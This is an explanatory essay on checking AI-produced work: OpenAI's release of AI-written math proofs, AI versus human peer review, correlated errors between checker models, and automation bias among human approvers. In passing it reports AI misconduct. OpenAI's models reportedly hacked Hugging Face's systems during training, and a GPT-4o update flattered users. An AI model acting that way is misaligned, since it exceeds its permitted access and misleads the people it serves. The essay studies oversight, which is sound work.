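On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and chosen which results to release, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, which a computer can check. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and about 216 did not. In August OpenAI had supplied Lean versions of its ten results (Willison, 2026). The October release contained many more results with a Lean proof, but also many without one.

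OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error. Either way, the error was found after publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

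His suggestion would have caused some delay. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 to write and check the proof in Lean. Other results may take longer, because some fields rely on definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean. But OpenAI could have started with the results that others depend on, since an error in one of those can invalidate several papers. Even after the Lean check, people must still examine the Navier–Stokes proof before the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution.

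For the results without a Lean proof, readers can rely only on OpenAI's judgement and whatever outside experts have had time to check. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some unformalised results may have problems. OpenAI has misjudged its own results before. In February 2026 it attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, and experts later found an error in an attempt it had thought correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

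At the end of November, Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42 per cent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These would help readers judge how often the model succeeds and which kinds of problem are hard for it.

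Checking the rest will take a lot of expert time. If each of the 216 unchecked main results took a specialist one week, one person would need more than four years. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant; only one had a formal check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. A journal can reject a paper and make the author rewrite it. Here the author had already published, and mathematicians had to decide whether the result was important enough to justify working out what the manuscript meant.

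OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it also records each correction as a new version and keeps the old versions public, so readers can see what changed. Because OpenAI hasn't released the prompts or the model, nobody else can repeat the work. Readers can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but they can't test OpenAI's claim that most of the proofs needed only one prompt.

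### Deciding whether to release a model

A laboratory must also decide whether a new model is fit for the public, and a kernel cannot check that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its scores on automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

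OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its release checks. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault could raise the ratings that outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the measurements looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for flattery, and let volunteers try some updates first. These changes give testers' doubts more influence, but they still depend on a manager acting on a vague objection when all the measurements look good.

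Companies find it easier to act on a visible incident. Ghaffary reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training, but only after finding that its models had already hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

A more recent dispute concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Its finding about the models' ability to automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and criticised the survey's wording and size. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

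METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the survey even after allowing for revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The review, published in May, did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's staff had been using since at least March. Evaluators working inside the company could examine such evidence earlier. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj lists their tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measurements. These tasks let them see the work before release but give them no power to stop it.

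## Using one model to check another's work

Anthropic and OpenAI use models to check output partly because there is too much of it for any staff to read. Journals and conferences can usually still find human reviewers, so they need to know whether a model would do the job better.

### AI reviews against paid experts

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, expected to find good reasons to keep human reviewers. He and his colleague Steven Worthington work on rapidPeer, a service that has experts review researchers' drafts before submission to a journal. It pays reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers.

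King and Worthington produced one set of AI reviews using only the manuscript and the instructions that human reviewers get. For another set, they wrote a special prompt and let the model search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews and chose the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time, according to Times Higher Education. That would be 26 of 30 judgments if each editor saw all ten pairs. King and Worthington also found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews, which made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

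The judges used rapidPeer's own criteria to rate how much each review would help an author revise a draft. The AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory, sources and figures. The service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model would pick the right papers to publish. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the advice led to better papers.

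A result of 26 out of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten papers from one service can't represent every field. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI-written reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which.

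Musgrave, an academic who reviews for journals, had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper and broadly endorsed its criticisms. The sample is small, and the judges ranked reviews without seeing the papers, so they could easily reward a confident criticism that was wrong. Scoring with a rubric also favours long lists, whereas a good human reviewer picks out the few points that matter. These objections weaken the rankings, but King and Worthington separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts.

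To test whether judges preferred the form of the AI reviews or their substance, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Their paper describes this test, yet Musgrave also complains that they offered none. If the complaint came from Claude's review, it shows a common fault in AI reviewing, which is to call something missing when the paper contains it.

### Whether AI judges favour machine-written text

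The style test was needed because models can favour text that other models wrote, as Laurito and others found in a 2025 study that King and Worthington cite. Choosing a judge model from a different company stops a model from grading its own work, but both models may still favour the same kind of prose.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests how much style alone can change the scores language models give to peer reviews. The researchers rewrote reviews in a different style without changing what they said about the paper under review, then scored both versions with 29 measures of review quality that rely on language models. Twenty-three gave significantly different scores to the two versions. When the researchers repeated the test with another judge model, 24 of the 29 measures kept the same classification, so changing the judge would not have solved most of the problem.

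A bias of this kind could explain why GPT-5.5 preferred every AI review while the editors sometimes chose the human one. Four choices out of 30 are too few to establish that. Style can also sway people, as the padded reviews in the NeurIPS experiment showed. An organisation that uses a model to rate AI-written work can check for such a bias by having people rate a sample without knowing who or what wrote each item.

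### Planted errors and expert ratings

Planting errors avoids the question of taste, because the researchers know what a reviewer should find. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues gave 15 models the medical papers from the *BMJ* experiment. According to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the human reviewers had found 27 per cent of the errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 per cent and the weakest model found more than half. In a further test on 58 trials published in 2026, detection reached 99 per cent. The newer papers are useful because a model's training text may have included accounts of the old experiment.

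Nihar Shah called the comparison a little unfair to people, since a model doesn't stop looking once it has found enough to reject a paper. That persistence is an advantage for an editor who wants errors found. But the detection rates don't show how many false criticisms an author would have to answer.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence.

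| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms were worth an author's time. The other two models were statistically level with the best human on that measure. The study limited each model to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. This limit may have helped the models by filtering out their weaker points. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as at least equal to the best human's about half the time.

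The AAAI conference tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. The model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all 22,977 papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

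The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

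The conference labelled the AI reviews, and people chose whether to respond, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings. Still, this is good evidence for adding an AI review to the human ones. It is much weaker evidence for replacing them, because only 14 per cent of committee members said the AI review changed their view of a paper, and nobody had to make a decision without human reviews.

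### How steady the scores are

Human reviewers often disagree, and a model can also give the same paper different scores from one run to the next. In October 2026 Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland reported nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs for each paper under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times on 56.5 per cent of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so on fewer than 35 per cent. Voss argues that a reviewer whose score for the same paper changes by even one point between readings isn't doing the job properly.

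That is too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model with a 94.5 per cent chance of giving its usual score in each run would do so ten times in a row on only about 57 per cent of papers (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Voss also reports that all ten scores stayed within one point of each other on 91.5 to 100 per cent of papers, depending on the model. A one-point change can decide the outcome for a paper near the threshold, but it makes little difference to the rest.

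The NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers, but they consisted of different people and made yes-or-no decisions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) offers a closer comparison, though on a different task. People and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed the scientific contributions of the same 50 papers twice, and the model repeated its judgments more often than the people did. So although the Auckland result shows that models aren't perfectly consistent, it isn't a reason to prefer human reviewers.

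Scores change much more when a company replaces its model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared reviews of the same submissions by earlier and later versions of the same models. The share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. No paper moved onto the accept side. Verma's results for lenient older models therefore don't show how strict a 2026 model is.

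Changing the model version affected the ranking of papers less than the share accepted. Across 57 papers, the rankings from Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. A version change would therefore matter fairly little to a conference that uses AI scores to decide which papers need early human attention, but it could lead a conference with a fixed cutoff score to reject hundreds of papers that would have passed a month earlier.

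Guo recommends checking any threshold against human decisions for each new version of the model. Old decisions are a poor test because the model may have memorised them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the first author of 27 ICLR papers from their titles alone. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 papers that it claimed to recognise, when Guo would have expected it to accept five.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

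An organisation that doesn't trust one model may add another. The benefit depends on how far the two have correlated errors, which are errors they tend to make on the same items. If one checker misses a share *m*₁ of faults and the other misses *m*₂, the chance that both miss a given fault is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The product *m*₁*m*₂ is the chance that both checkers miss a fault if their misses are unrelated. The rest of the formula adds the effect of ρ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same faults.

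If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of faults, the share that escapes both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Out of 1,000 faults, 40 escape when ρ is 0 and 120 escape when it is 0.5. When ρ is 1, 200 escape, the same number as with one checker.

A weaker checker can be more useful than a stronger one if its misses overlap less with those of the model it checks. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of faults. If a person checks its work and misses half of all faults, independently of the model, 100 faults in 1,000 will get past both. If a second model does the checking and also misses 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' misses, 120 will get past both. In practice the person's misses will be somewhat related to the model's, because subtle faults are hard for everyone to find.

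A team can estimate ρ, the correlation between two checkers' misses, by planting 100 faults and running both checkers. If each misses 20 faults, including 12 that both miss, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The estimate holds only for the kinds of fault that the team planted.

The same reasoning applies when a model reviews its own work. A coding agent that misunderstood a request may misunderstand it the same way during the review. Using a different company's model should help, and so should giving the reviewing model the original request without the agent's explanation of its solution.

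None of the studies of AI reviewing described here gives a value for ρ, but several suggest that it can be high. Four of the six OpenAI models that Verma tested accepted nearly all the papers they read. These four models therefore accepted nearly all the papers that deserved rejection, and a vote among them would have corrected almost none of these mistakes.

Running one model several times has the same weakness. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, by having it rate 230 papers from their abstracts five times. Averaging two runs improved its ranking of the papers, and a third run brought no further gain. But at a fixed pass mark, its verdicts agreed with the real decisions barely better than chance, no matter how many runs were averaged. The model scored nearly every paper too high,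 and averaging can't correct that because it only reduces random variation between runs.

Different models also tend to make the same criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. About 21 per cent of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with about 3 per cent of those from two people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because longer lists produce more pairs. If two reviewers have three criticisms in common, 3 of 16 pairs match (19 per cent) when each lists four criticisms, but 3 of 81 match (4 per cent) when each lists nine. Even so, models that share three criticisms out of four bring much less variety than people who share three out of nine.

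Two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw, so agreement on a criticism isn't an error in itself. The problem is that models can all miss the same flaws. The three models together raised only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' criticisms. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82 per cent of these were correct. A person and a model therefore complement each other better than several models do.

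Giovanni Tripepi, an epidemiologist at Italy's National Research Council, and Maria Fusaro, a kidney specialist there, sent a paper to an international journal and received two identical peer reviews, according to TecnoAndroid. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI and complained to the editor that reviews must be independent. The editor agreed to disregard both reviews and look for new reviewers. Tripepi took this as an admission that AI had written the reviews.

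He may be right, but two people who separately ask a chatbot for a review would normally get different wording. If the reports matched word for word, one person may have reviewed under two names, or the journal may have sent the same file twice. In each case the editor had at most one opinion, though the records listed two. Comparing the reports before sending them out would have revealed this.

### Checks that suit a model

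A model is most useful as a checker when something outside the model can confirm its answer. A database can confirm that a source exists, a calculation can confirm a total, and a test can confirm that a program produces the expected output.

| Question | What can settle it | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | A search of several databases | A program, with a person for doubtful cases |
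| Are the calculations right? | Doing them again | A model that can run code |
| Does the program pass its tests? | Running them | The build server; a model can suggest missing tests |
| Does the code do what the paper describes? | Comparing the two | A model, with a specialist to confirm what it finds |
| Is the result new? | Published work and specialists' knowledge | A specialist, helped by a model's search |
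| Is the question worth asking? | Argument among people who know the field | People who would use or build on the answer |

To measure some of these differences, Biswas and colleagues had one model insert 783 faults of known kinds into published papers and another judge whether AAAI's system had found them. The system found 76 per cent of the faults in correctness and 75 per cent of those in the evaluations, but only 45 per cent of those concerning the paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53 per cent, so the system left some of the faults it had found out of the final review. A single prompt without separate stages found 43 per cent of all the faults, compared with 64 per cent for the full system, so a publisher that just pastes papers into a chatbot shouldn't expect AAAI's results.

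The scientists who rated reviews for Kim, Yoon and colleagues praised the models most often for checking statistics and for reading the code behind a paper. One admitted rarely reading the code because it took too much time. Human reviewers could do this work but mostly don't, so a model that does it adds a missing check.

Their most common complaint was that the models didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although experiments at CERN usually keep that material internal. Models also wrongly reported omissions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, but the manuscript described the correction.

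Such criticisms create extra work for authors. Tripepi told TecnoAndroid that his group had to add formulas and coefficients to a medical scoring system meant for wide use, and that these only made the paper harder for doctors to read. An editor could have spared them the work by asking which of the reviewers' demands mattered.

AAAI's respondents mentioned poor judgement of novelty and importance more often than any other weakness in their written comments. *PRISM* (2026) found that human reviews of accepted papers scored higher on novelty than those of rejected papers, while AI reviews scored about the same for both groups. That comparison favours human reviewers, because their reviews help decide which papers are accepted. But the result agrees with the survey. Specialists also often know from conversations and abandoned projects that an idea is old or a question has gone stale, and a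 model can't learn this from published text.

Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* describes review as a conversation within a scientific community, in which an author can persuade a reviewer and question their judgment. A language model has no stake in whether a finding is true and can't be embarrassed by a mistake, and better accuracy wouldn't change that. Kim, Yoon and colleagues have built an AI reviewer that lets authors dispute a criticism, which it then defends or withdraws. That may correct misreadings, but an author still needs a person who can overrule the model and take responsibility for the decision. The article's objection applies less to a model that only looks for errors, since that task doesn't depend on conversation.

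### If every journal used the same reviewer

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. An author would submit the paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's official prompt, and their own response to that review. The editor would read all three, perhaps run another AI review with private prompts, and ask a human reviewer only when necessary. King thinks the process could take a week and a half.

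This would suit papers whose faults the model can find. But the author answers only the objections the model raised, so a problem it missed reaches the editor without comment. An editor with many submissions, and no specialist knowledge of most of them, would have little chance of noticing it.

King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviewing could make science "more homogenous and ordinary", because models tend towards conventional ideas. Musgrave similarly worries that prompts could fix in place whichever views dominated a discipline when the prompts were written. Human reviewers also resist unorthodox findings, but they don't all resist the same ones, and an author can try another journal.

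Suppose that a sound but unusual paper has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance at each journal. If its author tries four journals whose reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 68 per cent. If all four use the same model and it reaches the same verdict each time, the chance stays at 25 per cent. A shared reviewer would also stop more of the weak papers that get published because their authors keep submitting them. But the loss of a good paper that never appears is harder to remedy than the publication of a weak one, which readers can correct or ignore.

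So far this is mostly a prediction. King and Worthington did not measure the collective effects of AI reviewing, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that replacing one human reviewer on a panel with one model hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. There are some early signs of a shift. According to *Just Ask the Model*, the *BMJ Open* comparison found that AI reviews cover fewer themes and pay less attention to interpretation and originality. At the journal *Organization Science*, detection software found some AI use in more than 30 per cent of reviews, and those reviews dwelt more on theory and less on data, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026).

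Choosing models from different companies may do little to preserve variety in journal reviews. The twenty models in Guo's study gave a score of 2 or 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers gave other scores in 12 of 72. Variety matters because an unusual paper may depend on one reviewer who likes it far more than the others do.

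## Keeping human approval more than a formality

Many organisations still require a person to approve work that a model has written or checked. The requirement helps only if that person keeps looking for errors after weeks of finding almost none.

### Why approvers stop looking

Automation bias is part of the explanation, since accepting the output of a model that is usually right saves effort and seldom causes trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another became "more mindless" when in a hurry, and a third linked inattention to tiredness. Some noticed the lapse only when something went visibly wrong.

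Time targets can make careful checking impossible even for a conscientious approver. Someone who has to clear 60 reports in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a careful reading takes 12 minutes, they can read 35 reports properly, with no time left for the other 25.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and others had people search for a target on a screen. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only one display in 100 did.

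*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they dismissed more doubtful cases. The effect was not reliably smaller among radiologists and airport security officers than among novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the pooled estimate may be too high. The studies also tested visual search, and an editor looking for a false sentence may behave differently, though the editor faces the same temptation to dismiss doubtful cases.

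### How a better model can weaken its overseer

If the effect carries over to documents, overseers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the model becomes more accurate. At Wolfe's miss rates, an overseer checking 1,000 documents would miss 35 of 500 errors (7%) if half the documents contained one, and 3 of 10 (30%) if one in 100 did. Far fewer errors would get through, even though the overseer would be much worse at catching them.

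A better model can therefore still be worth having. But an organisation makes a mistake if it assumes that the overseer still catches errors as well as before, and uses that assumption to justify more output or riskier uses. If the model makes half as many errors per document but the overseer misses twice the share of them, each document is as likely as before to go out with an error, so producing more documents lets more errors through.

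Even a reviewer with no psychological weakness would check less as the model improved. *Counting the Bandages* sets out a model of a reviewer who weighs checking time against the cost of an escaped error. In its example, an error that is present takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when the chance that an error remains falls to

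5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and for about four minutes if 2 per cent do. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error, so the more accurate model saves eight minutes per draft but does not make the finished work more accurate. The finished work becomes more accurate only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, and at that point the reviewer should stop checking altogether.

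The result depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In an experiment in the same paper, a language model reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When its estimate of the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when its estimate was correct, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs rather than none. Because the reviewer was a model with the costs in its instructions, the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

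Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider a reviewer who earns a fixed sum for each correct item. Careful checking raises the reviewer's earnings only when the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from one in 10 to one in 100, the sum has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. They prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

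### What happened when researchers planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who consult ChatGPT. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting advice from GPT-4o. Half received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

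*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases had planted errors, so if the flawed advice did no harm in the others, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the affected cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. But 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from it.

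Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available.

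Programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

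A visible failure seemed to make programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the pattern holds, an alarming incident may do little to improve how carefully someone reviews reports a few days later.

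Programming expertise helped reviewers, with advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern in a study by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. An organisation that gives approval work to its most junior staff because it seems easy is therefore giving it to the people most likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion.

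### Where human oversight helped

The programmers' 28 repairs were still a gain, because the automatic checks had missed all of those defects. People may also notice things that a model overlooks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes are especially poor at noticing omissions. It cites a study by Biro and others in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, but caught omissions about as often as false statements. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

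Some kinds of help make overseers better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the same team as the physician trial, tested one with 72 physicians, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Some physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three different models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

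The traffic light can help only with errors that the rating models detect. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, as often happens when models have correlated errors, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may check it less closely than if there were no light.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI draft. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a firm that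 asked its staff which to use would probably pick the less effective one.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation should therefore judge an aid by how well people perform with it when the AI is wrong, because that is when oversight is needed.

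### What Article 14 requires

In some fields, European law will require human oversight of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the rule in the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
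- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. A program that ranks job applicants could fall under Article 14, but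 a chatbot that writes news stories or ordinary software generally won't. Most peer review, editing and code review is also outside its scope.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak given the physician trial, whose participants had just spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output. Article 14 also sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a training course, then give its staff 20 seconds to review each job application.

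A regulator might answer that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 20 seconds. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide by a compliance firm, notes that Article 26(2) also requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. That list omits time, without which an overseer can make little use of the other three.

### Who is responsible for an unread approval

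Suppose a bank gives an employee 200 AI-recommended loan refusals to approve each day. She has about two minutes for each, but comparing the income figure with the applicant's documents takes five. She approves a refusal based on the wrong income, and the applicant loses a house.

Her employer is mainly responsible for the missed error. It set the workload, could have worked out that the check was impossible, and saved money by not hiring more people. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that even a well-motivated supervisor has limited capacity, so neither a bonus nor a warning would give her the three extra minutes she needed.

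If her signature states that she compared the income with the documents, that statement is false, even if she didn't have time to compare them. She bears some responsibility for it if she could have refused to sign or recorded that she hadn't checked, but much less if she would have lost her job for refusing. If the bank had given her eight minutes for each case and she had spent them on something else, she would also be mostly responsible for the missed error.

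Holding employers responsible when staff approve output without reading it might let careless staff blame their workload, but an employer can usually show whether an approver had enough time, because the number of cases and the hours available are easy to record. Blaming the approver by default is worse, because the organisation keeps the savings from a hurried check while the employee takes the risk. Some professionals, such as lawyers who sign court filings, can't pass their duty to an employer in any case.

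Adding a "not reviewed" option beside "approve" and "reject" on the approval form would make responsibility clearer. Choosing it would send the item to a manager, who could find someone to read it or release it unread under their own name. Managers will dislike this option if staff use it 120 times a day, but they will then know how much work nobody is checking.

### Testing a check with planted errors

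The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. The tester copies real items, changes a figure, a quotation or a line of code in each, and mixes the altered copies with the ordinary work. The tester records every change and blocks the altered copies from release so that no planted error reaches a client.

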